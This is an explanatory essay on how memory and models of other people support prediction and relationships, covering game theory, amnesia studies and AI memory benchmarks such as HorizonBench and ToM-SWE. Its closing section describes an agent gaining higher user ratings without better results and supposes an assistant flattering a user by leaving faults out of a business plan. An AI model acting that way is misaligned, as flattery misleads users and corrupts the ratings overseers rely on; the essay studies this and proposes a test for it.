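*Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) shows that in some games Ann needs to store even less. Suppose that each time a player cooperates, that player loses a fixed number of points and the other gains a larger fixed number. If Ben reacts only to Ann's last *n* moves, she has a best reply that depends only on her own last *n* − 1. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, he copies her previous move, so *n* is 1 and she needs no memory. She does best by cooperating every time.

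#### Conditions of the result

Lesigang and colleagues also state that the original theorem requires the opponent's strategy to be fixed and to depend on a limited number of recent rounds. The players must care about their long-run average payoff, without discounting the future. LaPorte and colleagues later proved a similar result for players who do discount the future, and for games whose payoffs change from round to round among a limited set of possibilities, as long as the opponent's memory is limited and recursive.

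The theorem assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed, which excludes much of what happens between people. Press and Dyson describe strategies with which Ben can extort points from Ann. In one of them, his gain above the 1 point for mutual defection is always three times hers. Her best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives him an average of 3.73 points and her 1.91. While his strategy stays fixed, nothing she could remember would improve her score. She can improve it only if he is paying attention and might give in when she refuses to cooperate. Press and Dyson define a player with a theory of mind as one who believes the opponent has a strategy and can change it in response to her. This definition is narrower than those in the rest of the literature, but it covers the case that the theorem excludes.

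The game two people play also changes over time. One week Ann needs a lift to the airport, and the next she needs Ben to keep a secret. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports simulated tournaments in which the game kept changing and strategies such as tit-for-tat did very badly.

#### Learning who the opponent is

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem implies only that for each opponent, some short-memory strategy does as well as the long-memory one. That strategy may be different for each opponent, so Ann has to know which opponent she has to choose it.

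In the simple poker game, Ann earns 0.5 units per hand if she always folds against a player who never bluffs, or always calls against one who bluffs with every worthless hand. Neither strategy requires memory. But if she does not know which kind of player Ben is, considers both equally likely, and remembers nothing, she averages 0.25 units per hand no matter what fixed share of his bets she calls. Calling more often gains her as much against the player who bluffs as it loses her against the one who never does.

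Ann could double this by remembering one fact, whether Ben has ever declined to bet. A player who never bluffs declines to bet about half the time, while one who always bluffs bets every hand. Ann can therefore call until Ben declines to bet, and fold to all his bets from then on. In the long run, she earns close to 0.5 against either kind of player. The strategy she settles on needs no memory of how the hands went, as the theorem implies, but she needs memory to choose it and to know which one she chose. Press and Dyson similarly note that calculating the short-memory equivalent of a long-memory strategy requires playing or simulating the game long enough to learn which histories occur.

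Tournaments with many opponents confirm that this matters. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated evolving populations with 164 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well against a single opponent. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that players who remember only one round are at a disadvantage against several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can beat them. Extortion also depends on identifying opponents. According to *The Art of War*, the family of strategies that includes extortion is generally unstable in an evolving population, but can be effective if players can identify their opponents and adjust to each type.

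### Three tests of a relationship

Many people would say that a relationship needs more than a record of its history, because the same party has to have lived through that history. Three imagined cases help separate what is needed to predict a person from what else people may think a relationship needs.

A nurse takes over a patient whom a colleague has looked after for two years. She learns from the case file that he claims to feel fine when he is in pain, and that he refuses tablets unless someone explains what they are for. On her first morning, he tells her that he feels fine. She asks again and finds out where it hurts, using two years of evidence about him that she was not there to observe.

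The patient admitted his pain to the previous nurse partly because he trusted her, and he has no reason yet to trust the new one. If the file only notes that he admits pain when asked twice, the new nurse may expect too much. A better file would add that the previous nurse took six months to reach this point with him, so that the new nurse can predict he will be guarded with her. She inherits her colleague's model of the patient, but he has to build his model of her from the beginning.

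Two copies of an AI assistant might share one record of Ben, who talks to one on his phone and the other on his laptop. As long as each copy reads the record before it replies and adds to it afterwards, both will predict him equally well, and he can't tell that there are two. The record makes this one relationship from Ben's side, since the copies have no other connection.

The arrangement fails if the copies update the record carelessly. Suppose both read "eight out of ten", and Ben then keeps two more promises, one to each copy. Each copy changes the record to "nine out of eleven", and the second save overwrites the first. The record should be ten out of twelve, so one kept promise is missing. The copies could avoid this by adding entries to a log, without erasing each other's. A person who keeps the counts in her head never has this problem, which is one practical advantage of keeping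 state in one place.

In the last case, a fault swaps Ben's record with Cara's. The assistant's weights and instructions stay the same, but it now estimates a 0.25 chance that Ben will keep his next promise and a 0.75 chance that Cara will keep hers, so it is wary of him and relies on her. What it learned about Ben is still stored but no longer affects how it treats him. The assistant therefore has to keep each record attached to the right person as well as preserve it.

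The assistant could discover the mistake, but slowly. Ben's keeping his next four promises is about 33 times as probable given his own record as given Cara's. If he does keep them, an assistant that initially put the chance of a swap at one in a thousand would still put it at only about 3%. A friend who had mixed up two people's histories would notice as soon as she saw Ben's face, because she would recognise him by something other than his record of promises. An assistant that identifies Ben only by the name on a file has no such check.

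### Whether the record must include one's own promises

As in poker, Ann also needs to record her own moves if Ben reacts to them, because they affect what his behaviour means. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, illustrate this with a game in which a player can pay 1 unit to give another player 3, or keep the money. Players can be selfish, altruists who always give, or reciprocators, who care about another player's payoff to the extent that they think the other is a reciprocator too.

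Suppose Ann initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to Ben being a reciprocator and 0.25 to each of the other types. The table shows what she should conclude from his move, leaving out the occasional mistakes that the full model includes.

| Ann's own earlier move | Ben keeps the money | Ben gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Selfish | Reciprocator (0.67) or altruist (0.33) |
| She kept the money | Reciprocator (0.67) or selfish (0.33) | Altruist |

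If Ann has forgotten that she kept the money, she will take Ben's refusal as proof that he is selfish, when he was probably responding to her own selfishness.

Promises work the same way, because many are conditional. Suppose Ben promised to cook on two evenings if Ann did the shopping, and she recorded both promises as broken. If she had forgotten to shop, neither promise applied. His record is then eight out of eight, and the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The agent in the row of squares also needs to know its own last action to update its belief state. After one attempt to move without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the first square is 0.10 if it tried to go east and 0.90 if it tried to go west.

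This requirement seems to apply only to a participant whose conduct the other person responds to. Cara may have watched Ben deal with other people for years without ever promising him anything, and a biographer can model someone who died before she was born. Both need to record the promises of the people their subject dealt with, but they have no promises of their own to record.

To predict Ben, even a participant like Ann needs only his beliefs about her promises. If he wrongly thinks she promised to phone at six, he will wait by the phone, and if she did promise but he has forgotten, he won't. But what she told him is usually the best evidence of what he expects, so a record of her promises is hard to do without. She also needs the record if she intends to keep those promises.

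To keep a promise, an assistant has to recognise that the promise is its own, just as Ann had to realise that she was the woman in the green coat. From the stored entry "the assistant promised to remind Ben about his appointment on Friday", a system can predict that Ben will not set an alarm, even if it treats the assistant in that entry as someone else. But it would then not send the reminder, and Ben would miss his appointment.

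Of the four meanings of self, this comes closest to a self-model, though a narrow one. The system has to represent its commitments and use them to choose its actions, but it does not need to remember making them. The new nurse can read in the file that her colleague promised to ring the patient's daughter before any change of medication, and make the call herself. Likewise, if one copy of the assistant promises Ben a reminder, the other can send it. In both cases, "my promises" means the promises that whoever reads the record is responsible for keeping as part of their role, even if someone else made them. After the swap, the assistant would treat its promises to Cara as promises to Ben and send him her reminders.

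Some promises cannot be fully inherited, because they bind the person who made them. If the first nurse told the patient that she would come to his birthday, her replacement cannot keep that promise by going instead. The file then has to show who made the promise, so that the new nurse can predict the patient's disappointment and ask her colleague to come. She can learn that the promise was not hers from the name beside the entry.

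## How people with amnesia and AI systems with memory fare in long relationships

The new nurse has no memories of her patient, but she has a file about him. Someone with amnesia may have neither memories of a friend nor a file about them, even after years together. K.C. and M.L. passed standard theory-of-mind tests, but those tests are about strangers in stories, so they don't show how a person without episodic memory understands the people she knows. Researchers in Toronto studied this in a young woman they call H.C.

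### Imagining what relatives and friends were thinking

Soon after her premature birth, a lack of oxygen left H.C.'s hippocampus, which is needed for remembering events, at about half its normal size. She never developed normal episodic memory, although she finished school and has a fairly good memory for facts. *Examining the Relationship Between Autobiographical Episodic Memory and Theory of Mind* (Rabin, 2014) reports that she did as well as healthy women on many standard theory-of-mind tests. Tulving suggested that K.C. and M.L. could have used episodic memory to learn about other minds before their accidents, but H.C. never had that opportunity. Her results show that people can learn what these tests measure without normal episodic memory. She may not be typical, since *Examining the role of memory in social cognition* (Spreng, 2013) mentions another person with amnesia from early life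 who had trouble with complex social judgements.

Rabin, Carson and colleagues (2013), in *Imagining Other People’s Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, gave H.C. and 18 healthy young women a less structured task. Participants looked at photographs of events such as birthday parties and picnics, some showing their relatives or close friends at events they had not attended and others showing strangers. They imagined what was happening and what one of the people was thinking and feeling. The researchers counted elaborative details, which go beyond what the photograph shows. For example, they would count a statement that a woman is tired, but not that she is smiling.

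H.C. gave significantly fewer elaborative details than the healthy women about relatives and friends (p = 0.007), but not about strangers. When she repeated the test three years later, the difference for relatives and friends was only a trend (p = 0.08). She also gave slightly fewer details than average about strangers both times, so these counts do not separate the two conditions very clearly. The conditions differ more clearly in the proportion of her details that merely described the photograph. For relatives and friends, this was about half, compared with 12.5% for the healthy women. That difference was highly significant in both sessions, whereas her proportion for strangers was normal.

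The researchers' explanation is that people use remembered episodes to imagine the experiences of someone they know, and general knowledge to imagine a stranger's. H.C. tended to mention simple emotions that she could read from the picture, such as excitement. By contrast, a healthy participant said a mother was pleased because her daughter was having so much fun.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. The instructions told participants not to draw on past experiences, and Rabin and colleagues suggest that H.C. may have thought this also ruled out facts she knew about her relatives. The study also measured how much participants imagined but not how accurate they were, so a participant could have described her cousin's thoughts in great detail and been wrong about all of them. A stricter test would ask the cousin what she had been thinking. It could also give H.C. written notes about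 each person beforehand. If the notes brought her up to the level of the healthy women, her difficulty would be a lack of information, which a record can supply.

An experiment with healthy people gives some reason to expect that notes would help. In *Individualized Theory of Mind (iToM)* (Ciaramelli, Bernardi and Moscovitch, 2013), 29 people read the life stories of two fictional characters, one unlucky in love and the other unlucky at work. They then read scenes in which someone made a tactless remark to one of these characters or to a third they knew nothing about. Participants felt more for each of the two familiar characters when the remark concerned the area of life in which that character had been unlucky. This effect was larger in participants who had recalled more details from the life stories. A few minutes with a written record was therefore enough to change how they responded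 to each character. Reading the life stories did not make them better at noticing that a remark was tactless, because general knowledge was enough for that.

Rabin also scanned H.C.'s brain during the photograph task and found that her activity matched the healthy women's in every condition, even though her descriptions did not. This is another reason not to infer that one ability depends on another just because their brain activity overlaps.

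### Friendships without remembered episodes

Maintaining a friendship takes more than predicting what a friend will do. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, used a standard questionnaire to compare the relationships of K.C., H.C. and a man called D.A. with those of healthy people. D.A. had lost much of his memory to a brain infection in 1993, twelve years after K.C.'s accident. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for them, while H.C. answered for herself.

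| Measure | Person with amnesia | Average for healthy people | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | K.C. 5, D.A. 6 | 9.7 | No |
| Close friends made since the amnesia began | K.C. 0 | 5.1 | No |
| Close friends made since the amnesia began | D.A. 1 | 3.4 | No |
| Share of close relationships that are with immediate family | K.C. 80%, D.A. 83% | 49% | No |
| Social activity (1 = several times a week, 7 = never) | K.C. 7, D.A. 7 | 3.4 | Yes |
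| Close relationships | H.C. 7 | 8.1 | No |
| Close relationships outside the family | H.C. 2 | 4.9 | No |
| Social activity (same scale) | H.C. 7 | 4.5 | No (p = 0.06) |

The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the friendships are normal. K.C. had made no close friends in three decades, the lowest possible score, but the 20 healthy men varied so much, from none to 16, that even a score of zero could not have differed significantly from theirs. K.C. and D.A. seem to have kept their families and some older ties but rarely formed new ones.

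H.C. did better than K.C. She had two close relationships outside her family, one of them with her fiancé. Davidson and colleagues note that she uses her smartphone to organise her social life and her computer for social networking. These external records may partly substitute for memory. But H.C. also had a lively personality, strong family support, and relatives and friends who had never known her without amnesia. K.C. had more widespread brain damage, and his accident had changed him from an outgoing thrill-seeker to a reserved man. Nobody tested how H.C. would manage without her phone or whether one would have helped K.C.

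Other people can also serve as the record. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, mentions a woman with amnesia who, with a lot of help from her husband and parents, raised two children and kept a few close relationships.

### Out-of-date knowledge and written reminders

People with amnesia often remember facts about those they knew before it began, but have trouble updating them. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks after a friend's father, who died last year. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a man who married his fiancée in 1933, after the accident that caused his amnesia, and kept introducing her as his fiancée. He still helped her when they climbed mountains, because he had known before the accident that she found it difficult. His model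 of her let him predict where she would need help, but it did not include their wedding.

A man with amnesia could learn from a notebook that he is married, but only if he thought to look in it. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, describes a 19-year-old with severe memory problems who trained intensively for six months to use a notebook. In this method, patients record appointments, names and feelings, and learn in stages what each section is for, how to write in it, and how to use it in daily life. The amnesic patient H.M. apparently never used written reminders. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he may have found such notes difficult to write and later to understand. A log can replace a memory only if someone writes down the right things and consults them at the right time, and a person or a program can lack either skill.

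Learning something alongside a friend may also be more useful than hearing that the friend knows it. *What's in a Name?* describes experiments in which people learned invented names for imaginary creatures, either with a partner or alone. Those who learned alone were told that their partner had learned the same names. Everyone then learned some extra names that their partner did not know. When they later described the creatures to the partner, those who had learned together were much better at avoiding names the partner would not recognise. Those who had only been told what the partner knew also adjusted, but less well.

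This does not show that a relationship needs shared experience, because watching a partner learn each name also provides separate evidence about each creature. Someone who is told "your partner learned these too" gets only one sentence covering them all. A fairer comparison would put a note beside each picture saying whether the partner knew its name. If people with the notes did as well as those who had learned together, the advantage of learning together would come from having the information at hand when they spoke.

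Past conversations may help people adjust to a partner in some ways even if they cannot recall having them. In one kind of experiment, two people repeatedly describe the same set of pictures to each other, and healthy pairs need fewer words each time. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, a review of such experiments, found that in some of them, people with amnesia cut down their words as much as healthy people did. However, they were slower to switch from phrases such as "a dancer" to ones such as "the dancer", which signal that both people already know the picture. In other experiments, they did worse than healthy people on both measures.

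### Why a summary of the present loses the past

A language model with a full transcript should have none of these problems, since it can reread every word. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether models can use a transcript to follow someone's beliefs as they change. Its test, DToM-Track, has 5,794 multiple-choice questions about short conversations between two characters. In one, Alex wants a restaurant table for that evening and assumes he can book the same day. The manager then tells him that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The questions include what Alex believed before learning this, what he believes afterwards, and when his belief changed.

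Six older or smaller models averaged 63.9% accuracy on the current belief and 67.5% on when the belief changed, but only 27.7% on the earlier belief. Guessing would score 25%. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.3% on current beliefs and 40.9% on earlier ones.

One would expect this pattern from a system that stores only a summary of the present. Suppose it keeps a single entry for what Alex believes about booking and overwrites it when he learns the rule. The entry now reads "24 hours' notice", as it would if he had known the rule all along. The system must give the same answer about his earlier belief in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

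The lost belief can still help predict what happens next. If Alex had already told Cara to meet him at the restaurant that evening, she will turn up even though he has since learned he was wrong. A system that keeps only his current belief could predict that he will try another restaurant, but to predict where Cara will be, it would also have to keep the old belief and the time it changed, or keep the conversation.

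However, the six models saw the whole conversation with each question, so the old belief was still available to them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recent information interfered with retrieving it. The two smallest Llama models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on earlier beliefs, which is worse than guessing and fits this explanation. In the restaurant example, one of the wrong answers is Alex's current belief, and models that tended to pick such answers would do worse than chance.

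The size of the effect is less certain, because only 340 of the questions are about earlier beliefs, a language model wrote the conversations and other models checked them, and there was no human comparison group. But the models all had a record with the information they needed for both kinds of question and did not use it well, so the comparison does separate storage from retrieval.

### Preferences that change without an announcement

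Assistants that people use for months have to deal with much longer records, and several benchmarks test how well they do this. LongMemEval has 500 questions that require a model to combine information from different conversations, work out the order of events or notice that a fact has changed, according to *MemFold* (2026) and *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026). PersonaMem tests whether a model can follow a user's changing preferences and make suggestions that suit them. *PERMA* (2026) summarises studies in which models struggled to infer unstated preferences and apply them consistently, especially after conversations about other things.

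*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separates remembering what a user said from knowing what the user wants now. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. In one example, a user likes to discuss philosophy through questions and answers. She later becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but does not say so. The assistant must choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

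When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have by picking evenly among the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all questions right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five other models had answered wrongly without the history. A model that defaults to the obvious reply will therefore usually be wrong.

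In both tests, the models may be relying on the latest clear statement, which would explain why this result differs from DToM-Track, where models did better on the new belief than on the old one. Alex says in the conversation that he has changed his mind, so his latest statement gives his current belief. The chief executive never says that he has changed his, so the latest clear statement gives his former preference.

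Every model's accuracy fell when software searched the history for passages related to the question. A search for how someone likes to discuss ideas will find what she once said about it, but probably not the conversation about her promotion. Mem0, a system that builds and updates a store of memories, did no better than giving the model the full history. Two of the newest models were no more accurate when given only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

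That sentence is a small part of an explicit model of the person, and it helped because someone else had already made the inference. But it may also have contained information that the history did not. Only some users express their new preference in later conversations, and nobody can be sure from a promotion alone that a woman will tire of philosophical questions.

The researchers' own study of people shows how uncertain such guesses are. It followed 160 people for 13 weeks, who rated six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events moved between two and five of these preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If Ann heard only that something had happened in Ben's life, she would usually be right to assume that he still likes what he liked before. HorizonBench counts that assumption as an error whenever the preference has changed. Reasonable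 caution may therefore explain some of the models' mistakes, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, since models still favoured the old answer when the user had expressed the preference within two weeks of the question.

### Learning how someone wants to be helped

Users also differ in how they want an assistant to behave. Ben might be happy for it to answer work emails by itself but want to approve every message to his family. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether assistants learn such preferences. Four simulated users each have 99 sessions with an assistant over four simulated months. Each user has 14 preferences at work and 14 in private life, and five of these 28 change along the way. The users never state a preference outright but only react to what the assistant does, for example by complaining about a long explanation.

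The researchers based the users on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, but changed their names and other identifying details. This precaution was sensible because a model without any memory could guess 53.2% of the preferences when given the character's identity, but only 46.4%, close to chance, when given just the disguised profile.

Mem0 and two other systems that searched stored memories for relevant passages did no better at choosing the right behaviour than an assistant with no memory. A fourth system, which kept its memories in files, did better but applied preferences where they did not belong. Such an assistant might learn that Ben wants it to answer his work emails without asking him first, and then message his mother without asking him.

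As with Ben's promises in busy and quiet weeks, the file has to record when a preference applies. This requires a better-organised record, but not a different kind of memory. Even when the right preference was available, models tended to fall back on their usual behaviour. Similarly, Llama correctly stated what a character knew but then predicted the wrong action.

### A coding agent with a model of its user

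The strongest evidence that an explicit model of a person helps comes from software engineering. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired an agent that writes code with a second agent that keeps track of the user. The second agent stores its information in three layers:

- complete records of past sessions
- an analysis of each session, including what the user was trying to do
- an overall profile of the user, built from those analyses

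The profile might note that a developer likes short answers, wants all questions asked at the start, and expects tests before code. While working, the coding agent can ask the second agent what the user probably wants. The second agent reads the profile, looks up old sessions if necessary, and replies with suggestions. It updates the profile after each session.

To test this, the researchers turned 500 real programming problems into vague requests from simulated users with different habits. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The coding agent solved 59.7% of the problems when it worked with the second agent, while an ordinary coding agent solved 18.1%. The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5% for what appears to be the same comparison, but the gap is over 40 points either way.

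More information does not fully explain the gain. A third version of the coding agent could search records of past sessions but had no profile or second agent. It did worse than the version with both on every model tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching old sessions lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a small trial of 100 problems, a single agent that handled both the code and the model of the user solved only 27%. The separate agent seems to have helped by turning old sessions into specific advice, so the coding agent did not have to sort through them while it worked.

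But some of the benefit came from having a second agent think about what the user meant, even without knowing the user. On another set of vague requests, with no past sessions to learn from, adding the second agent still raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%.

The simulated users may also have exaggerated the value of a profile. They have the full description of the problem, but some refuse to answer questions once work has begun, or answer only the first question in a list. An agent that knows these habits can ask the most important question at the start and learn what is wrong with the code, while an agent that doesn't know them may never find out. Real colleagues have such habits too, but few are so strict about them.

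Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% with changes. The study had no comparison group, so these figures show that the developers found the advice sensible, but not that it made them work faster or better. Zhou and colleagues make no claim about productivity.

In this design, the agent does not need to have lived through the relationship. The published example of a profile describes the developer's habits and lists past tasks, but does not describe the agent. The coding agent that benefits from the profile does not write it. In this respect, the profile resembles the chess models of individual players, which learn from games they did not play. Unlike those models, the profile can be read and corrected by a person.

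### Satisfied users and flattery

An assistant that knows what someone likes could also use that knowledge to tell him what he wants to hear, whether or not it is true. The ToM-SWE results show why satisfaction alone is a poor measure of whether a model of the user is helping. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding the second agent raised the simulated users' average rating from 2.57 to 3.62 out of 5, but it also raised the rate at which the agent failed to solve a problem and still received a high rating, from 8.8% to 21.5%.

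Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users had not been misled about the outcome. In 61% of them, the users valued a systematic investigation, and in the rest they valued clear communication and visible progress. However, the users were language models following written profiles, and the second agent's job was to infer the contents of those profiles. An agent that did this well would get higher ratings even if its code was no better.

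Suppose Ben's profile says that he takes criticism badly. An assistant could reasonably use this to explain the faults in his business plan gently, or it could flatter him by leaving faults out. A researcher could test for flattery by giving the assistant the same plan with and without that line in the profile and checking whether it mentions fewer faults when the line is included.
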